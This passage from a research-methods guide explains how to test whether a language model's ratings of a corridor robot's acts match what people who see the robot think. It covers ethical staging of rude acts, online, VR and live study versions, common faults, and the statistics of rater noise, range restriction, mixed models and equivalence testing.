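Two ratings and one kind of behavior are enough for most purposes. The rating questions could be "How appropriate is what the robot did?" and "How uncomfortable does this make you?" Both work in every medium, so researchers don't need to ask readers how they *would* feel and everyone else how they *did* feel.

Complaints about speed are worth measuring separately from complaints about manners. When Rueben and colleagues asked 17 questions about a chess-playing robot, people's answers about rudeness and coming too close grouped together, but the wish for the robot to drive more slowly belonged to a different group, so a single politeness score could miss that complaint.

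Tsoi and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how the robot moved and to base some of their ratings on that. This instruction keeps people from rating the robot's looks, but it may also make its movement seem more important than it would in everyday life. A team studying everyday judgments should ask about what the robot did first and how it moved afterwards.

The behavior should be one that people can easily refuse, which rules out jumping aside. After the encounter, people could choose between a route past the robot and a slightly longer one, or they could set the distance at which they want the robot to stop. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants moved through the frames of a video to set how close a robot came to a person. Online viewers could stop the corridor robot in the same way.

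Live sessions also produce reactions that nobody planned to measure. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) used recordings to count how often people described discomfort or laughed at a robot's response to its own mistake. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) linked interviews with passers-by, where possible, to video from the robot's side. In the corridor, an interview could show whether somebody ignored the robot because they disliked it or because they were on the phone.

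The study should end by asking participants whether they think a person was steering the robot, since those who suspect this may blame that person for the robot's behavior. Asking earlier would give them the idea. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) asks viewers the same question about each video.

### Staging bad manners

The acts that people dislike are the hardest to stage fairly. Actors can often play two people talking in the robot's way while participants watch from nearby, which shows how bystanders judge the act with little risk. But to learn what it is like to be in the robot's way, a study needs participants to stand there themselves.

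Before participants agree to take part, the team should warn them that the robot may come close, interrupt or make mistakes, and tell them that they can stop at any time. Without this warning, they would not have consented to what they experience. The team need not say which of these things the robot will do, because a full description would spoil the reaction. Afterwards, the team explains what it staged and lets participants withdraw their data. If the study includes a breach of confidence, the robot can reveal information about an invented patient.

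The robot needs a speed limit, a soft bumper and an operator with a stop switch, and an ethics board has to approve the plan. The study of the swearing robot staged a mild fault, with approval from the university's ethics board. The robot made a mistake and then said nothing, swore or commented without swearing, and the same trained operator controlled it for every participant. Consent is harder to get from passers-by, so a robot among people who haven't agreed to take part should do only what it would do in normal service.

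Virtual reality is the better choice for acts that could injure someone, such as cutting off a person with a walking frame. Participants in a headset can step aside or refuse to move, but they know the robot can't hurt them, so they may feel less discomfort than they would in a real encounter. Hauser and colleagues consider virtual reality a possible substitute for real encounters but did not test it. A team can test it by staging a few harmless acts both in the headset and in the corridor. If people rate those acts differently in the two settings, they would probably rate the dangerous ones differently too.

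### Three versions at different costs

| Version | Link 1: model to readers | Link 2: readers to people who see the robot | Link 3: ratings to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and video online | Yes | As far as watching on a screen | Stated intentions only |
| Video and virtual reality | Only with readers added | As far as a simulated encounter | Behavior without physical risk |
| Live, with bystanders | Only with readers added | Yes, for the few acts staged | Behavior at a first meeting, or tolerance if the robot stays for weeks |

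All three can also compare the model directly with the people who saw the robot.

Only the *online version* can easily cover all 72 clips. Tsoi and colleagues paid online participants 5 dollars for about 20 minutes and laboratory participants the same hourly rate, so a live study costs more mainly because of staff, space and scheduling.

Interactive vignettes can make the online version more like an encounter. Lee and colleagues define them as vignettes whose content or presentation changes in response to what the participant does. They name three features that help, though a vignette doesn't need all of them: participants can look and move around, the robot reacts to them, and they can influence the order of events.

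In their own study, participants played tic-tac-toe with a simulated robot arm in a web browser. The software recorded where participants stood, and most kept to the left of the board, away from the arm. Everyone started facing away from the robot, so anyone who did nothing was easy to spot. In a corridor version, participants could keep talking, step aside or block the way. The drawback is that each person then has a slightly different encounter, and the model must be given a description of each one.

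The *virtual reality version* needs a headset and more supervision, so it suits fewer people and fewer acts. It can put participants in the speakers' place and record when they move. The team can add the readers from the online version if the acts and questions are the same.

Hauser and colleagues' Vid2Real method helps researchers decide what is worth staging in the *live version*. Researchers first plan the live study in detail, even if they may never run it. They then film the robot in the planned location, doing what it would do in the live study, from the viewpoint of someone walking up to it. The video results show which comparisons a live study could settle. Hauser and colleagues would have needed an estimated 6,902 people to detect a difference in how socially intelligent the robot seemed when it only looked and when it only asked for help. They therefore staged the more promising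 comparison, between a robot that just waited at the door and one that looked and asked for help.

A hidden operator steered the robot so that it would behave as it had on video. Of the 13 people who met the robot that looked and asked, 11 opened the door, compared with one of the 13 who met the waiting robot. Online viewers' ratings of the videos had correctly predicted which robot would get more help, but not how little the waiting one would get. Viewers had rated their own likelihood of helping it slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

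Some of that gap may come from the participants. The online viewers were 39 years old on average and the people at the door were 21, so even this carefully matched study can't fully separate the effect of the medium from the effect of who was recruited. Its planned sample of 22 was also based on an effect size from viewers who had seen every version, so it was probably too small for a study with separate groups. The encounter also varied more at the real entrance than in the video. Some people missed the robot's head movement and only heard it speak, and others walked at a pace that threw off the robot's timing.

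A live study can cover perhaps six of the 24 acts. If the team picks the acts on which readers and viewers disagreed most, it will learn more about why they disagree, but it will underestimate how well the texts predict live judgments. Choosing the acts at random gives a fairer estimate.

### How such studies go wrong

| Fault | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The texts flatter the model | The model matches viewers much better on the team's texts than on outsiders' narrations | Narrators who know neither the hypothesis nor the model's answers |
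| Medium and recruitment change together | Local and online readers rate the same text differently | One pool, or a local group of readers |
| Each act has only one execution | Ratings shift when somebody films a second take | Several executions from the start |
| The robot is a novelty | Ratings drift from the first encounters to the later ones | A practice session, and repeat visits |
| People judge the robot's looks | Ratings of its acts follow how much each rater likes a photo of it | The same photo for every reader, or a second robot performing the same acts |

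The first fault can occur without dishonesty. Someone who has spent weeks testing a model knows which details affect its ratings, and will tend to mention that two people "have to step back" because the model rates the act sensibly when the description includes those words. A narrator from another department might instead mention the coffee that one of them spilled.

Appearance is a particular problem when comparing written scenarios with a robot people see, because readers without a picture may imagine anything from a robot vacuum cleaner to an android. A photo shows readers what the robot looks like without revealing how it moves. The model should get the same photo or a description of it.

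The robot's novelty is harder to remove. A practice session lets people get over their first surprise, but it can't make them as used to the robot as colleagues who have shared a corridor with it for a month. Only repeat visits can show whether their ratings stop changing, and the team has to follow up with the people who stop coming.

A study that uses only one execution of each act is the most misleading, because the problem will not be visible in its data. If the robot in the film moves gracefully when it passes between two speakers but jerkily when it waits beside them, viewers may prefer the pass because of how the robot moves. The team will then mistakenly report that people like robots to go through conversations.

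## How to analyse such a study: a worked example

Suppose a team films 24 actions of its corridor robot in three executions each. Twenty people rate each of the 72 clips, and a language model rates the 24 actions from one-sentence descriptions. The model's scores correlate at 0.67 with the observers' average ratings. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The model may be mediocre, or it may be very good but correlate less strongly because the sentences leave out how the robot carried out each action and because 20 people give only a rough average. The team can work out how much each of these two limitations lowers the correlation.

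### Splitting the variance

Suppose first that the team had asked an unlimited number of people, so that every clip has an exact average rating. These averages vary because people like some actions better than others, and some executions of the same action better than others. The two sources of variation add up when measured as variances (squared standard deviations). Let the variance between actions be 1.0 unit and the variance between executions of the same action be 0.5 units. Execution then accounts for a third of the total of 1.5. On a seven-point scale, one unit might be 0.3 squared points, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.55 points between actions and 0.39 between executions.

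Because the text names only the action, the model's correlation over all clips can be at most √(1 − 1/3) = 0.82, by the formula given earlier. If the model's scores correlate at 0.90 with the observers' averages for the 24 actions, the correlation over all clips is 0.90 × √(1 − 1/3) = 0.73. Multiplying is safe here, unlike in the chain from model to readers to observers, because the model gives all three executions of an action the same score, and that score can't correlate with the differences between them.

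A better language model could therefore raise the correlation from 0.73 to 0.82 at most.

A team can use existing data to guess the split before it films anything. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) collected 15 people's opinions on each of 1,000 simulated living-room scenes with a robot. People found vacuuming or carrying big objects less appropriate when the robot was very close to somebody. They found starting a conversation more appropriate when the robot was close and facing the person. A predictor given only the name of the action would miss these differences. The scenes were still pictures, though, so the data can't show how much speed or timing would add.

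### Allowing for rater noise

With only 20 raters per clip, the averages contain some noise. The intraclass correlation (ICC), in its simplest form, is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between the clips. It is also the correlation to expect between two people's ratings of the same clips. If it is 0.2, the clips' variance of 1.5 is a fifth of the total of 7.5, and the remaining 6.0 is noise. Averaging over 20 people cuts the noise to 6.0/20 = 0.3, so the reliability of the averages is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result directly from the number of raters *k*:

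reliability = k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC)

Even if a model predicted every clip's exact average, its predictions could correlate with the noisy averages only at the square root of the reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this limit as its "human noise ceiling". Here the ceiling is 0.91, so noise lowers the model's correlation from 0.73 with the exact averages to the 0.67 that the team observed. To correct for the noise, the team divides 0.67 by 0.91, which recovers the 0.73 apart from rounding.

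An ICC of 0.2 is realistic, though it may look low. *SCRIBE* found values between about 0.25 and 0.40 for its ratings. According to *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, the person being judged explains only 10–15% of the variance in first impressions. Tjomsland and colleagues report Cronbach's alphas of 0.85 and 0.89. If they calculated alpha across their 15 raters, the ICC would be around 0.3. But alpha can also measure how similarly people rate different actions, so a team should check what a published reliability measures before using it to plan a study.

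Rater noise can also look like an effect of execution. In the example, the average ratings of the three executions of an action would have a variance of 0.8, of which 0.3 is noise. A team that forgot to subtract the noise would calculate execution's share as 0.8/1.8, or 44%, instead of 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

Some models predict poorly even after we correct for noise in the ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used captions to predict how safe people would rate the places in images. The correlation was 0.26, with a median of five ratings per image. An average of five ratings is noisy, but the correlation was only 35% of the estimated ceiling, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

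The correction is of little use when reliability is very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models as judges, estimated the reliability of its human averages at 0.73 for families of tasks but only 0.09 for single occupations. Correcting a correlation at the level of occupations would more than triple it, including any part that was due to chance. A study with reliability this low would benefit more from collecting more ratings than from applying the correction.

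The corrected correlation of 0.73 measures how well the model predicts the average of everyone's ratings. Its correlation with a single rating from one person is only 0.73 × √0.2 = 0.33. Some of what the formula treats as noise is probably stable differences in taste between people. In *SocNav1* (2019), three people labelled scenes of a robot near humans, and each agreed better with their own earlier labels (weighted kappa above 0.75) than with the others' labels (0.61 to 0.71).

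The model's answers also vary. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this by including the model's reliability in the ceiling. For a robot, that would be right only if the robot also averages several answers. If it asks the model once before each act, people are exposed to the variation, so the team should leave it in the score.

### When the robot performs only approved acts

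The robot now performs only acts that the model rates highly, which shrinks the spread of the model's scores to *u* = 0.3 of its former size. This would happen, for example, if the scores were evenly spread and the robot used only the top 30% of the range. *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives a *u* of 0.41 for keeping only the top 10% of a bell-shaped distribution. Because *u* depends a good deal on the shape of the distribution, a team should calculate it from its own scores.

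Leaving rater noise aside for the moment, the formula given earlier for the acts that a robot carries out puts the correlation at

r′ = 0.73 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.73² + 0.73² × 0.3²) = 0.31

The model is the same and so are the observers, and yet more than half of the correlation has gone. The variances show why:

| Source of variance in observers' averages | All acts | Approved acts |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between actions that the model predicts | 0.81 | 0.07 |
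| Differences between actions that the model misses | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Differences between executions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| Share due to execution | 33% | 66% |

The filter has removed most of the differences the model could predict but none of the others. Execution now accounts for two thirds of the variance, so people's remaining objections are mostly to how the robot does things. Even a model that predicted every action's average exactly would reach only 0.59 on these actions. A team in this position will probably gain more from improving the robot's braking than from improving the language model.

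The same thing happens with real data. In *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, scores on two American college admission tests correlate at 0.66. Among students who scored above 1,200 on one of them, the correlation is 0.43. The spread of scores in this group was 0.51 times its original size, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 for that reduction. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) also found that correlations between the scores of quality-rating software and human opinions changed a lot within a narrow range of quality.

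The filter may still be useful despite the correlation of 0.31 among the approved acts. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it has admitted. But 0.31 is the relevant figure if the team wants to know whether the model can choose the best of the approved acts.

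A team that has ratings only for approved acts can estimate the correlation over all acts by replacing *u* with 1/*u* in the formula. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* describes a function that does this. The estimate can be very uncertain. If 7 of the 24 acts are approved, with 21 clips, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.65 (wider if we account for some clips showing the same action). The correction widens this interval to between −0.43 and 0.94, which includes both moderate negative correlations and very strong positive ones.

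Because of rater noise, the order of the corrections matters. The approved clips differ less from one another, so the same 20 raters give averages with a reliability of only 0.72, and the team would observe a correlation of 0.26. Hunter and colleagues correct first for rater noise, using the reliability in the selected set, which gives 0.31, and then for range, which gives 0.73. Correcting for range first and then dividing by the square root of the same reliability would give 0.79, which is too high.

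The formula also assumes that the model's scores alone decided what the robot did. If an operator or a safety program also vetoed acts, the restriction is indirect and the formula usually corrects too little. In *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) studied outcomes with only two values, such as whether somebody complained. They treated the unseen outcomes as missing data and filled them in many times with plausible values. In their simulations, this was more accurate than the usual formulas.

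### One model for all the ratings

A mixed model estimates all these parts together. For person *i*, who rates execution *e* of action *a* in medium *m*, it is

y = μ + β_m + α_a + γ_am + η_ae + b_i + ε

The first four terms come from the earlier formula for comparing media: the overall average, the medium, the action, and what this action gains or loses in this medium. The new terms are the effect of the execution (η), the rater's general leniency (b) and a remainder (ε). The remainder includes the rater's personal taste in actions, because each rater sees only one execution of any action. The effect of the execution is zero for people who read the bare sentence.

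The medium is a fixed effect because the team wants to know about text and video in particular. The action, execution and rater terms are random effects, meaning the model treats them as draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that only a model with random effects for the stimuli supports conclusions about other stimuli of the same kind. The stimuli need not be a strictly random sample, as long as the researchers could have chosen others.

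Suppose the team estimates that, of the observers' action variance of 1.0, 0.8 is shared with readers (α) and 0.2 is specific to video (γ), and that the readers' variance splits in the same way. Readers' and observers' action averages then correlate at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80, which is the missing figure for link 2. If the team adds the language model's scores as a predictor of the observers' ratings, the unexplained variance between actions should fall from 1.0 to 0.19, while the execution variance stays at 0.5.

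The mixed model also shows when more participants won't help. As *Power contours* (2019) explains, the number of stimuli and their variance limit what a study can detect even with infinitely many participants. If the team stages six acts live, with one execution of each and the same variances as on video, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference between live and text ratings will extend more than half a point either way, however many people take part. With 24 acts and three executions of each, enough participants could narrow the interval to less than 0.2 points either way.

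### No difference, or too few people?

Suppose 40 people rate one clip, 40 others rate its written description, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/40) = 0.22 standard deviations. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.44 standard deviations. If the true difference were exactly 0.44, half of such studies would miss it by chance. For 80% of studies to detect it, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 0.63 standard deviations. That is almost a full point on the scale, so a difference of half a point would usually go undetected.

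Psychologists often take a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, mostly on the strength of a non-significant result. An equivalence test, as described for the comparisons of media, instead asks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a stated margin. The ordinary test and the equivalence test can disagree, as four invented results with a margin of half a point show:

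| Difference (90% confidence interval) | Different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70 (0.40 to 1.00) | Yes | Not shown |
| 0.20 (−0.35 to 0.75) | Not shown | Not shown |

The ordinary test alone is not enough to distinguish the first result, which is encouraging, from the last, which is uninformative.

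Lakens gives a real example about moral judgments. An experiment with 21 people per group reported that seeing organic food made people judge others much more harshly. A repeat with groups of 95 and 89 people found averages of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The margin was 0.384 points, based on the difference the original study could have detected, and the repeat ruled out any larger difference.

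A small study is likely to pass an equivalence test only if the margin is wide. By Lakens's figures, an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero requires 49 people per group for a margin of 0.6 standard deviations and 36 per group for a margin of 0.7. In the example, two groups of 40 can therefore support a margin of about one point, while a margin of half a point would require about 155 people per group.

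The team has to set the margin before it sees the data, or it could choose one wide enough to contain its interval. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin from research on back pain, 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. A robot team could likewise show people pairs of clips and find the smallest difference in ratings at which most of them notice that one clip is ruder. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* had no such basis and used a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing against that margin with two separate groups would take more than 1,700 people in each.

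### What a developer could claim

An equivalence test tests only whether the ratings are similar in level. To compare how the actions rank, the team needs a second criterion, also fixed in advance, such as a correlation whose 95% confidence interval stays above 0.5. This is hard to meet with 24 actions, since even a correlation of 0.80 between action averages has an interval from about 0.59 to 0.91.

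Comparing two kinds of ICC is a quick way to spot a model that ranks items correctly but rates them too high or too low overall. The consistency ICC ignores a constant offset, while the absolute-agreement ICC is reduced by it. If the consistency ICC is clearly larger, there is a systematic bias (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). Model A from the earlier example rated everything one point too high, so its consistency ICC is 1 and its absolute-agreement ICC is 0.84.

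Predictions often rank effects well but are poorly calibrated. Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons in which the effect sizes that language models simulated correlated with the human ones at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but the models overestimated the effects. A robot developer using such a model might correctly rank two ways for the robot to pass and still overestimate the improvement from switching to the better one.

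In the table, "transfers" means that the model's ratings met the criterion when compared with the judgments of people who saw the robot. If a result is too uncertain to meet a criterion, the developer can't yet make that part of the claim. Every claim covers only this robot, acts like those on the list, and the medium in which people saw the acts.

| Result | What the developer could claim | What the developer could not claim |
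|---|---|---|
| Ranking and level both transfer | The model can choose between actions, and a fixed cut-off on its scores works about as intended on average | That people will like every execution, or tolerate the robot day after day |
| Ranking transfers, level does not | The model can choose the better of two actions | That a score of 4 means people find the action acceptable; the cut-off has to come from observers' ratings |
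| Level transfers, ranking does not | People's average rating over the whole set will be close to the model's | That the model can tell which action people prefer |
| Ranking transfers over all acts, but not among approved ones | The model screens out many acts that people dislike | That it picks the best of what remains, or that the remaining acts will go down well however the robot performs them |
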